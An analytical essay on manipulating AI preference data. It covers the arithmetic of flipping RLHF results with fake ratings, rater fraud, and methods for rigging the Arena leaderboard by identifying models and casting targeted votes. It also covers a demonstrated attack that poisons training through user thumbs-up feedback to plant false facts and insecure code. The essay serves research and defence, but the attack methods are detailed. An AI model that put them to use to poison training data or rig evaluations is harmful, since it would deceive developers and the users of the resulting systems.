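The civic record suggests six predictions about the people who judge AI answers. Each has a mechanism and a condition under which it should fail, so evidence from AI preference data could count against it. The analogy between voters and raters is loose in places, because an AI company can drop a suspicious rater without a hearing, which a city could not do to a voter, and can pay raters extra for careful work.

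### How many dishonest ratings flip a result

Training a chatbot on preference data is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models used in RLHF rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e<sup>−gap</sup>), where the gap is A's score minus B's.

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time. The fitted score gap between them is then the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.41 in A's favour. If attackers who always choose B supply a share f of the ratings, A's share falls to 0.6 × (1 − f), which is below half once f exceeds one-sixth, or about 16.7%.

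| Attackers' share of ratings | Ratings for A | Score gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 59.4% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 16.7% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 45% | −0.20 |

If attackers supply more than 16.7% of the ratings, B has the higher score, and training pushes the chatbot towards B. This threshold is lower when honest raters are more evenly divided, so contested questions are the easiest to manipulate. If honest raters preferred A only 52% of the time, attackers would need 4% of the ratings, but if they preferred A 90% of the time, attackers would need more than 44%.

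### Attackers will go for identity before the voting rule

People who want to distort a rater pool will probably try false or multiple identities before they try insincere voting. Whoever forged ballots in Elbląg did not need to know how the city counted them. An extra account adds a full vote under almost any rule, while an insincere vote helps only in certain situations, which the voter has to recognise. In the example above, one person facing 1,000 equally active honest raters would need just over 200 accounts to make B win.

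A better rule cannot solve this if extra accounts are free. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every rule that treats the alternatives alike, never makes people regret voting, and gives nobody a reason to vote twice. With two alternatives, the most responsive of these rules follows the voters when they are unanimous and otherwise flips a coin, even if 100 people choose A and only one chooses B. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) shows that no deterministic rule meets all three conditions if voters may hold any preferences.

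*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) shows that even a small cost per account changes this. Suppose an extra vote costs 1% of what a voter would gain from winning. The best rule then gives the leading alternative a 50% chance of winning, plus one percentage point for each vote it leads by, so a lead of 50 makes it certain to win. An extra vote raises a voter's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, so it is never worth more than it costs. In a large electorate the lead is nearly always bigger than 50, so the majority's choice nearly always wins.

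The result depends on people acting alone. Two allies who split the cost of an extra vote each pay half as much for it, and a large enough group can afford many. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups. At the same 1% cost, if each voter's chance of preferring A is between one-third and two-thirds, this rule goes against the majority at least 49% of the time in very large electorates, about as often as a coin flip would.

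The prediction should fail where creating a false identity is more trouble than it is worth, for instance if a company employs its raters directly and knows them by sight. An attacker there would have to rely on insincere votes.

### Intermediaries paid to fill quotas will cut corners

AI developers often find raters through other firms. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists Scale AI, Upwork and Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, among the channels. If an intermediary is paid to deliver a set number of people with set characteristics, and the buyer sees only their profiles, the intermediary can save money by taking shortcuts, even if it doesn't care what the recruits will say. The Irish recruiter who filled assembly seats through friends and family apparently had no interest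 in what the recruits would say.

A much larger case occurred in market research. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, several people connected with the survey firm Op4G decided in 2014 to raise its revenue by fabricating data. They recruited people, called "ants," to pose as genuine survey takers for a nominal fee. A second firm, Slice, was also involved. Prosecutors charged eight people in connection with $10 million in billing, and at least three have pleaded guilty.

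Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that bogus data was sold between 2014 and 2023. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University who had worked with Op4G for years, had just used the firm for a survey on meditation. He learned of the charges when a colleague sent him the press release.

Cheating of this kind should be rare if the buyer itself contacts a random sample of recruits and pays only for those who pass, or if suitable people are so easy to find that cheating saves nothing.

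### Free choice of what to rate will multiply a small group's power

Suppose 1,000 questions each have 99 honest ratings, with 60% for A as before, and attackers add another 1,000 ratings, which is 1% of the new total. If the company assigns questions at random, each question receives about one hostile rating and A's expected share falls to 59.4%. If the attackers can choose, they might put all their ratings on 50 questions, or 5% of the questions. Each of those questions then receives 20 hostile ratings, 16.8% of its total, and A's expected share falls to 49.9%.

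Honest ratings vary by chance, so A would still win on roughly half of those 50 questions. If the attackers concentrated on 25 questions instead, A would lose on nearly all of them.

A company may collect only one judgment on each pair of answers, so a "question" in this example is better read as a narrow topic, such as one politician or one product. The reward model also learns from ratings on similar topics, which could dilute the attack or spread it.

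The danger is greatest where few honest people rate. If no honest voter has scored an item, a single attacker can give it any score she likes, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out. Taking the median instead of the average doesn't help, because with only one vote both are equal to that vote. Their remedy limits each voter's effect on any item to a fixed amount, L. A simple version chooses the score z that minimises

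z² ÷ (2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each submitted score.

The sum alone would produce the median, and the extra term pulls the result towards zero. With L = 1, a lone attacker who submits a score of 100 moves the item only to 1, and five attackers can move it no further than 5. Honest voters face the same limit, so even if everyone agrees that an item deserves a 10, it takes ten voters to reach that score.

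Random assignment should remove most of the advantage, and it is one reason the dishonest raters simulated in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* had to be so numerous. The protection disappears if raters can skip tasks and receive others instead. Attackers who skip 19 out of 20 tasks can put all their ratings on the 5% they want, so a company would also need to limit skipping or at least check who does it.

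### People will misstate attributes that are rewarded and hard to check

A company that wants a balanced pool may look for raters with unusual political views, and one that wants expert judgments may pay nurses or lawyers more. Either policy gives other people a reason to claim those attributes, like the volunteer for a climate assembly who pretends to be unconcerned about the climate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research in which a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers falsely claimed certain demographics, experience or devices in screening questions to reach better-paid tasks.

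Health researchers have the same problem. *A call for action on imposter participants* (2025) cites a finding that up to 68% of researchers suspect fraudulent participants in online studies. This figure is the share of researchers with suspicions, so it does not show how common lying is among participants.

Based on three case studies, *Flagged for Fraud* (2025) lists signs that a participant has falsely claimed to be eligible, such as being unable to describe the medical condition in any detail. It separates strong signs from weaker ones that honest participants also show. Many concern contact details, such as an invalid phone number or a home address where nobody lives. Checks like these might help an AI company catch people who lie about their location, but not someone who falsely claims to be a political moderate.

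The prediction should fail if people cannot tell which answer pays. A company could ask about twenty attributes without saying which one it needs, and pay everyone the same. This works less well against someone with several accounts, who can give different answers on each and see which account gets the work.

### Rules that reward diverse support will attract fabricated diversity

Ordinary RLHF pools all ratings and gives no bonus for agreement between raters who usually disagree, so attackers have no reason to look diverse. They would have a reason if a company adopted a bridging rule like that of Community Notes, or a rule that protects the least satisfied group.

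Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that chooses whatever leaves the least satisfied rater best off. In a concrete version, two raters, Ann and Ben, judge answers on brevity and warmth. Ann cares only about brevity, and Ben cares about both equally. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

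| | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Ann, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the lower value is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the method chooses A. If Ann falsely reports that she dislikes warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's lower value falls to 0 and the method chooses B. As a result, Ann gains 0.25 and Ben is worse off.

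An attacker with several accounts could create a whole neglected group, or give her accounts opposite rating histories and then have them agree. This should not work if the company sorts raters by something they cannot choose, such as a verified country of residence. But verified attributes may not predict well who disagrees with whom, which is why Community Notes uses rating histories.

### Gaming will grow with the stakes and their visibility

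Attackers weigh the cost of extra votes against what they might gain. Most people with a mild opinion won't pay a few dollars a month for a fake account, but a company whose product is at stake will hardly notice the expense. Attackers also need to see the effect of their votes to learn which tactics work. Public rankings of AI models, where changes in position are easy to see, should therefore attract more gaming than private training data, whose effects appear much later and are mixed with those of everything else that went into the model.

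This prediction has the weakest support of the six in the civic record. The Polis consultation on Uber had high stakes but no proven attack, while the German coronavirus survey appears to have been attacked despite its low stakes. Organisers may also look harder for gaming when the stakes are high, so more reported cases would not necessarily mean more gaming. The prediction would be wrong if well-audited, low-stakes private data turned out to be gamed as often as public rankings.

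### What one strategic rater can achieve

The theory of strategic raters starts from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Conitzer and colleagues apply to AI feedback. In their example, two people rate an answer 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5, but if she gives it a 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 either way. Keeping the aggregation method secret might discourage such tactics, but Conitzer and colleagues compare this to relying on obscurity for computer security.

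Raters who can only choose between two answers can also exaggerate. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, which amounts to a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this can give raters a reason to misreport.

For example, suppose 100 raters compare all three pairs among answers A, B and C. Of these, 45 rank them A, B, C and the other 55 rank them B, A, C. B comes first with 155 wins to A's 145. If 11 of the 45 falsely say that C is better than B, B drops to 144 wins and A comes first. None of the 11 lied about A and B, so a company that checked only that comparison would find nothing wrong.

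Whether this tactic works depends on how the company uses the scores. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that ordinary RLHF can have the same average effect on people as a lottery that draws one rater at random for each question and follows her choice. They assume that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that users ask the same mix of questions as in training, and that the chatbot chooses between answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts.

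If raters always choose the answer they prefer, nobody gains by lying under this lottery. Falsely claiming to prefer C to B only makes the chatbot choose C more often when choosing between the two. The tactic works again if the company trains the chatbot to give the top-scoring answer every time. Real training is in between, because companies push the model towards high scores but limit how much training can change it.

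The protection also weakens when raters are unsure. Suppose one of 100 equally active raters slightly prefers A and would honestly choose it 60% of the time. By choosing it every time, she raises A's overall share by a modest 0.4 percentage points. If A's overall share is 60%, adding a second account that always chooses A would raise it by about as much, because the lottery draws from whoever is in the pool. She could also keep adding accounts. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the company implicitly sets each rater's weight when it decides who enters the pool.

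A single rater can do much more damage if the method estimates everyone's preferences separately and then adds them up. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one liar makes the result almost worthless. A version with 101 raters works like this:

- 100 raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01, and the last cares only about humour.
- Answer A is highly accurate. Answer B is inaccurate and very long, with a trace of humour.
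- Nobody cares about length, but the last rater claims to care about it with a weight of 1.

Her claim counts as much as the other 100 weights together. With the right numbers, B narrowly wins, and the total benefit to all raters falls from about 1 to about 0.01. A cap on how strongly one person can claim to care would block this example, though not every kind of lie. Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this kind of exaggeration because each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the rater feels.

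### The price of robustness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method that never rewards lying can do k times worse than the best possible result. Their proof turns such a method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves little except dictatorship, where one rater's preferences decide the result. Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other 99 raters, while another answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. The rule picks the first answer, for a total benefit of 1, when the second would have given 99. This is a worst case, and it depends on placing no restrictions on raters' preferences.

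The random lottery has a similar weakness. If 99 people slightly prefer A and A would seriously harm the hundredth, the lottery still chooses A 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting loss of benefit has no upper limit in theory. They also applied the lottery to real judgments on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. There it lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit, because the datasets did not contain this pattern.

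To avoid such losses, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that nearly removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median across raters for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. The most a rater can gain by lying is on the order of √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain.

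The proof assumes that the company can adjust each feature independently. That is doubtful for chatbots, since a more detailed answer is usually also longer. The method also needs a lot of data. One part of its possible error is proportional to k√(d/n), so if the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

Hao and Duan instead give more weight to raters who turn out to be accurate. In their model, drivers report on traffic, and road sensors later show who was right. They prove that drivers then have no reason to lie, and that the gap between the platform's average error and the average error from always following the best driver shrinks over time. The proof covers only questions with a correct answer that someone eventually checks. That excludes contested questions, such as which of two answers about abortion is better, where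 an attacker has the most to gain.

A company could also accept that some accounts are fake and require a larger majority before it changes anything. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that can protect the status quo from fake voters and still let genuine voters change it, as long as no more than a third of the votes are fake. If a fifth of the votes are fake, the fakes and half of the genuine voters together make up 60%, so a proposal needs more than 60% to show that most genuine voters want it. If a third are fake, the threshold rises to 67%, which is every genuine voter. An AI company could apply this by keeping its current model unless a large enough majority of raters prefer the new one, but flaws that 55% of honest raters want fixed would then remain.

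### Do paid raters care how the model turns out?

The main objection to this theory is that it assumes raters want to influence the model, when most paid raters just want the money. Someone who judges answers about countries she has never visited, for a chatbot she may never use, has little reason to vote strategically. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey of people who do small online tasks for AI, the need for money was the main motivation, given by 557 respondents. Of the 599 who reported their earnings, nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month. The survey covers data work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

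*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also starts from this assumption. It models annotators as people who choose how much effort to put in, so it treats carelessness as the usual problem and examines how a company should pay them to put in more.

Careless raters do less harm than attackers if they choose at random. If half the ratings in the first example were random, A would still get 55%. But careless raters often share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer. If B is longer, raters with that habit always choose B, and they flip the result at the same 16.7% share as deliberate attackers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent ratings in two datasets leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was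 harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A skewed result is therefore poor evidence of strategic rating unless investigators can rule out habit.

Three of the six predictions survive the objection because money alone can motivate the behavior, even in people with no opinion about the model. A worker can open a second account to get paid twice, a recruiter can cut corners to fill a quota cheaply, and an applicant can claim to be a nurse because nurses earn more.

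The other three need someone with an interest in the result. Raters who want only money have no reason to concentrate on one politician or to make their accounts look like opponents, and they won't try harder to cheat because the model is important. They may respond to higher pay, though, so better-paid tasks should attract more false claims even if nobody cares about politics.

The objection is weaker for pools of ordinary users and volunteers, some of whom do care. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from unvetted users and judging their reliability by whether they prefer the answers of a model known to be better. This should filter out people who click at random, but probably not a campaigner who rates honestly on all but a few topics.

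Ratings from a paid pool can reflect more than the raters' own interests. *A call for action on imposter participants* lists sociopolitical motives alongside financial ones, and an outsider who cares about the result could pay raters to vote her way. Where many raters earn under $30 a month, paying them might cost less than creating fake accounts.

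## Experiments and field reports on gaming of AI preference data

Researchers have tested several of these predictions on Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes. In simulations, a few hundred dishonest votes were often enough to raise a model's rank. Real cases are fewer and mostly involve AI developers or people cheating for pay. One experiment suggests that a single user's feedback can change a chatbot for everyone.

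### Why people might rig Arena

Arena, which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the names and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into scores. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but Arena counts only votes cast before they see the names.

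The ranking is now worth a lot of money to some people. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. People also bet on the results. Struct lists a prediction market on the score of the next Claude Mythos model and another, settled by Arena's ranking, on whether DeepSeek will have the top model. If gaming grows with the stakes and their visibility, Arena should attract a lot of it.

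### How voters can recognise a model

A voter who wants to promote one model first has to recognise its answers. The easiest way is to ask the model who it is. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that models answered "Who are you?" with their own or their developer's name more than 90% of the time. Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's identity, so asking does not help anyone rig the ranking, but it can still identify models on the live site. Singh, Nan and colleagues used this method there for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and traced 64 unreleased models to ten companies, but could not identify another 14.

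Huang and colleagues also found a way to identify a model without using its name. For each of several hundred prompts, they collected 50 answers from a target model and 50 from other models, and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. On ordinary English prompts, it recognised the target's answers with 92% to 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was even higher on prompts in other languages or about mathematics. Using only the length of an answer, accuracy was about 70%.

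This classifier has to be trained on each prompt separately. Huang and colleagues estimate that if Arena refused to count repeated prompts, an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 to prepare each new one. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) weakened that defence by training a detector that also works on prompts it has not seen. They made a copy of the target model, used it to produce close imitations of the target's answers, and trained the detector to tell the real answers from the imitations. Given two answers, one of them from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, the detector picked out that model's answer 89% to 100% of the time, compared with 63% to 89% for counting words.

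The task is harder than these accuracy figures suggest, because the target took part in every comparison that Cho and Kim tested. With 129 models on the site and random pairing, a given model appears in only about one battle in 65. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the other battles, its false alarms will outnumber its correct identifications by about three to one. Most of the resulting votes would go to other models and do little for the target.

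### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard containing about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker kept starting battles but voted only when it identified the target, sometimes mistakenly.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

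The gap between votes and battles supports the prediction that free choice of what to rate multiplies a small group's power. An attacker who could choose the models would need only 696 battles to reach first place, but random pairing raises that number about 65-fold. Arena weakens this protection by letting people leave a battle without voting. An attacker can skip the roughly 64 unwanted battles for each one she votes in, like a paid rater who skips tasks until a useful one appears.

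A daily limit on battles would help only if accounts are hard to get. If each account could start 100 battles a day, 15 accounts could start 45,000 in a month.

An attacker can also use battles in which the target does not appear. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a false vote for a weak model over the target's closest rival helps the target.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who votes in every battle this way. They found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one example, rigged votes raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it only one. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their hundreds of votes should be compared with the tens of thousands of battles in the table, not with the 696 votes. The reduction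 in battles is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because the two studies promoted different models under different conditions. In Cho and Kim's simulations, voting against competitors as well as for the target reduced the number of battles needed by about 70%.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler rule on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. The attacker votes for the target model whenever it appears, and otherwise votes for the worse answer. She only has to recognise the target, since she can judge the other answers herself. With up to 10,000 extra votes, this rule raised models by up to 15 places and could put 15 different models in the top five. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

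This partly undermines the prediction that attackers will try false identities before insincere votes, because on Arena a program can vote insincerely by applying one rule to every battle. However, an attacker who keeps choosing the worse answer will stand out unless she spreads her votes over many accounts, so she may need both false identities and insincere votes. The simulations also don't show which tactic a real attacker would choose.

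Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. But some of its specialised rankings, such as those for coding and search, are about as small as the one in the study. Models just below a cluster of competitors with similar scores are the easiest to promote, since a small gain takes them past several at once.

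New models are also vulnerable. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Suppose a model has won 600 of 1,000 battles against typical opponents. Adding 100 rigged wins would raise its score by about 27 points on Arena's scale. If it had won 12,000 of 20,000 battles, the same 100 votes would add less than two points.

### Changing the ranking with honest votes

Users on Arena choose their own questions, so they can help a model by asking about subjects on which it does well and then voting honestly for the better answer. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, questions in Hungarian raised the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place, and questions in Croatian raised a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 extra votes could change a model's rank.

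These gains are probably exaggerated. The researchers created the extra votes by copying existing battles and included any language with at least 20 battles. They then picked the language in which each model had ranked highest. A model that was lucky in 20 Hungarian battles would keep that luck in every copy, but not in new battles. The researchers obtained similar gains, of up to 14 places, when they grouped questions by traits such as creativity or mathematics. These groups are broader, so the result is less likely to depend on a few lucky votes.

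The tactic still supports the prediction about free choice, because random pairing does not stop voters from choosing the topic. It also closely resembles mobilization. A thousand Hungarians who join Arena on a newspaper's recommendation would have the same effect as a thousand votes from a company that wants to promote Reka Core. Arena could limit both effects by giving each language or type of question a fixed weight, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give Hungarian.

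A developer can also help one model by entering others. Suppose 100 voters compare every pair of models, and A and B tie with 50 votes each. A's developer then enters model C. The voters who prefer A rank the models A, C, B, and the rest rank them B, A, C. All 100 voters prefer A to C, but only 50 prefer B to C, so A now leads B by 150 wins to 100.

In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised the target model by up to 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven. Combining this tactic with well-chosen questions raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. None of the six predictions covers adding models, because this tactic does not depend on what raters do. It is more like proposers choosing which projects to submit in participatory budgeting.

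Elections in the Pacific offer some evidence on how to limit manipulation. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and earlier research cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that both strategic voting and strategic nomination worked there. The same tactics were apparently much less successful in Nauru, which gives a full point to a voter's first choice, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third and so on, so positions near the bottom of the ballot make little difference.

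Fleisig and colleagues adapted this idea to Arena by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change mainly prevents extreme cases.

### What has happened on live sites

All the vote-rigging results above are demonstrations by researchers, who worked on copies of the data to avoid distorting the real ranking. When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

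Since then, an anonymous person has claimed on an internet forum to have rigged Arena's votes with a script and made money by betting on the ranking. Others in the discussion put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that a script would not be enough to get past its protections but, as one commenter pointed out, did not say whether it had found and blocked these votes. If true, the claim would fit the prediction about stakes and visibility, because the person could see the votes' effect in the ranking and profit from it by betting. But without the voting records, outsiders cannot tell whether the votes changed the ranking or the person just won a bet.

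In the clearest known case of gaming by a developer, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena in April 2025, which it had customised to appeal to human raters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the publicly downloadable version, and tightened its rules. Meta tried to improve its result through the model it entered, and the votes themselves may have been honest.

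Developers can also gain by testing several versions of a model in private. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that private testing and uneven access to data favoured some companies over others. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed parts of the study and defended the site's integrity.

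Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several versions of a model. If a tested version goes on sale, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, but they will not remove the benefit of tuning a model to what voters like, because the new voters will probably like the same things.

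In June 2026, the maintainers of RoboArena, a robotics benchmark, said they had found some evidence of manipulation and had changed their procedures (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). The announcement suggests that manipulation is not limited to the largest commercial rankings, but it is weak evidence for any particular prediction because it does not explain who was responsible or how they did it.

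### Arena's defences and what it discloses

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding CAPTCHAs and a login when the study appeared.

The researchers divide the cost of an attack into the one-time cost of building a detector, the cost of accounts, and the cost of each battle or vote. They estimate that without defences, the detector, at about $440, is almost the only expense. If attackers also had to prepare a new prompt for each of 45,000 battles, the cost would rise to about $99,000. Attackers with a detector like Cho and Kim's would avoid most of that expense, so defences that make accounts harder to obtain are probably more durable.

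Arena can also look for unusual voters. Huang and colleagues estimated how honest people vote on each pair of models, then flagged anyone whose votes were so unusual that an honest person would produce them less than 1% of the time. This caught attackers who voted for their target model and chose at random in other battles, but it missed those who followed the public ranking in other battles, because their votes looked ordinary.

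To catch them, Arena could publish slightly inaccurate scores and look for voters who copy the errors. Larger errors make these attackers easier to find but the public ranking less useful. Whatever the size of the errors, a test at the 1% significance level would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million honest voters. Asking flagged voters to pass another check would do less harm than deleting their votes.

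The effective attacks may be the easiest to detect. Someone who always prefers the worse answer when the target is absent will soon have a very unusual record, while someone who votes only for the target looks more like an enthusiast. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's votes on unrelated models consistently help the same one. They also suggest preventing people from viewing many battles without voting, which would stop them from getting around random pairing.

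Arena's public documents explain the pairing more fully than the screening. Under its policy, publicly available models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. Arena reweights the votes so that these adjustments do not bias the scores, but they can still make an attack easier. If a new model appears in one battle in ten instead of one in 65, its supporters need to start less than a sixth as many battles to cast the same number of votes for it.

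Neither the policy nor the FAQ discloses how Arena screens voters, how many votes it discards or how many honest votes it removes by mistake. Some secrecy is sensible because attackers could use the details, but Arena could publish the number of votes it removes without revealing how it finds them. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the ranking calculation more easily than the screening.

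Arena does not use a bridging rule, so none of these attacks tests the prediction about fabricated diversity.

### Fraud among paid raters

The main problem with paid raters is fraud for pay. The closest parallel is the fraud at the survey firm Op4G, which supports the prediction that intermediaries will cut corners to fill quotas. But Op4G sold market research, so the case does not show how common such fraud is among companies that supply AI raters.

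Some Mechanical Turk workers made false claims to get better-paid tasks, which supports the prediction that people will misstate their attributes when it pays. Such claims can also distort the results. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which Mechanical Turk workers and school teachers rated computer-generated text very differently. If a company pays extra for teachers and gets ordinary workers who claim to be teachers, it may train its model on the wrong preferences, even though no one intended to influence the model.

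AI-written answers are another problem. A company that asks raters to explain their choices can check the explanations for AI writing, perhaps with tools like those that recognise models on Arena. But when most raters are honest, even a fairly accurate detector will wrongly flag many of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 95 raters who use AI and 45 who don't, so about a third of those flagged will be innocent.

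A rater who only has to choose between two answers could ask a chatbot and copy its choice, leaving no text to examine for signs of it. Test questions with known answers might not catch her, since a good chatbot will usually get them right. If many raters did this, the company collecting the ratings would be training its model partly on another model's preferences while believing they came from people. It could measure how often raters agree with popular chatbots, but honest raters also agree with them much of the time.

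Shared and sold accounts are hard to detect for a similar reason. A company may verify a nurse's licence when she joins and still not know that her cousin does the work. Repeating the identity check at random times would catch some of this, but it would add delays and require raters to give up more privacy. A sudden change in a rater's speed or judgments is weaker evidence, because the rater may be tired or have received a different kind of task.

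Careless answers are easier to find but harder to interpret. The inconsistent annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues removed may have been honest, since some questions about harm are difficult and people may answer them differently on different days. A company that removes all inconsistent annotators may also lose the people who find a question hardest, and be left with annotators who seem more certain than the public is.

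Companies can control paid raters more closely than they can control visitors to a public website, but this does not fully protect them from manipulation. Huang and colleagues think it is almost impossible to stop a wealthy attacker who hires many real people to vote. Someone who secretly paid members of a rater pool would be just as hard to stop, because each account would belong to a real person and most of that person's other work could be honest.

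### Feedback from ordinary users

Many chatbots let people rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. If a company trains on these ratings, one person may be able to influence the answers that everyone else receives. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLM Hypnosis*, using only ordinary prompts and votes. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a user can sometimes get it to produce the statement she wants. She then gives that answer a thumbs up, and training on the feedback makes the model more likely to repeat the statement.

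Without special access to the training data, the researchers used this method to teach models false facts, make them write less secure code, and plant plausible but false financial news. The models learned new claims, not just a different tone, and those claims persisted after training. This research demonstration does not show that anyone has changed a commercial chatbot this way.

The experiment supports the prediction that letting people choose what to rate gives a small group more power. On a popular subject, a single user would rarely supply enough of the ratings to change the result. But if she invents a company and rewards false statements about it, she may supply all the feedback on that subject, even if her ratings are a tiny share of the whole dataset.

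This also casts doubt on the idea that attackers will learn little from tampering with private training data. They would probably have trouble detecting a slight change in how a model discusses politics, but a made-up fact is much easier to check because they can ask the new version of the chatbot about it. False financial news could also be profitable, so some private data may be a more tempting target than the prediction about stakes and visibility suggests.

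A company could reduce the risk by limiting how much any one user can affect training, and by ignoring feedback on a subject until several unconnected people have rated it. The second rule would block an attacker with one account, but not an attacker with ten. It would also delay corrections from the few people who know an obscure subject well. For factual claims, the company could check answers against reliable sources instead of relying on ratings, though this would be expensive for millions of conversations.

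Attacks on leaderboards and on training data may also overlap. Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help improve them. People who flood the site with Hungarian questions could affect both the ranking and what a developer works on next. If a developer also trains on the votes, a campaign to promote one model could influence the behaviour of another. Arena removes personal information before sharing the data, but its policy does not mention removing suspicious votes.
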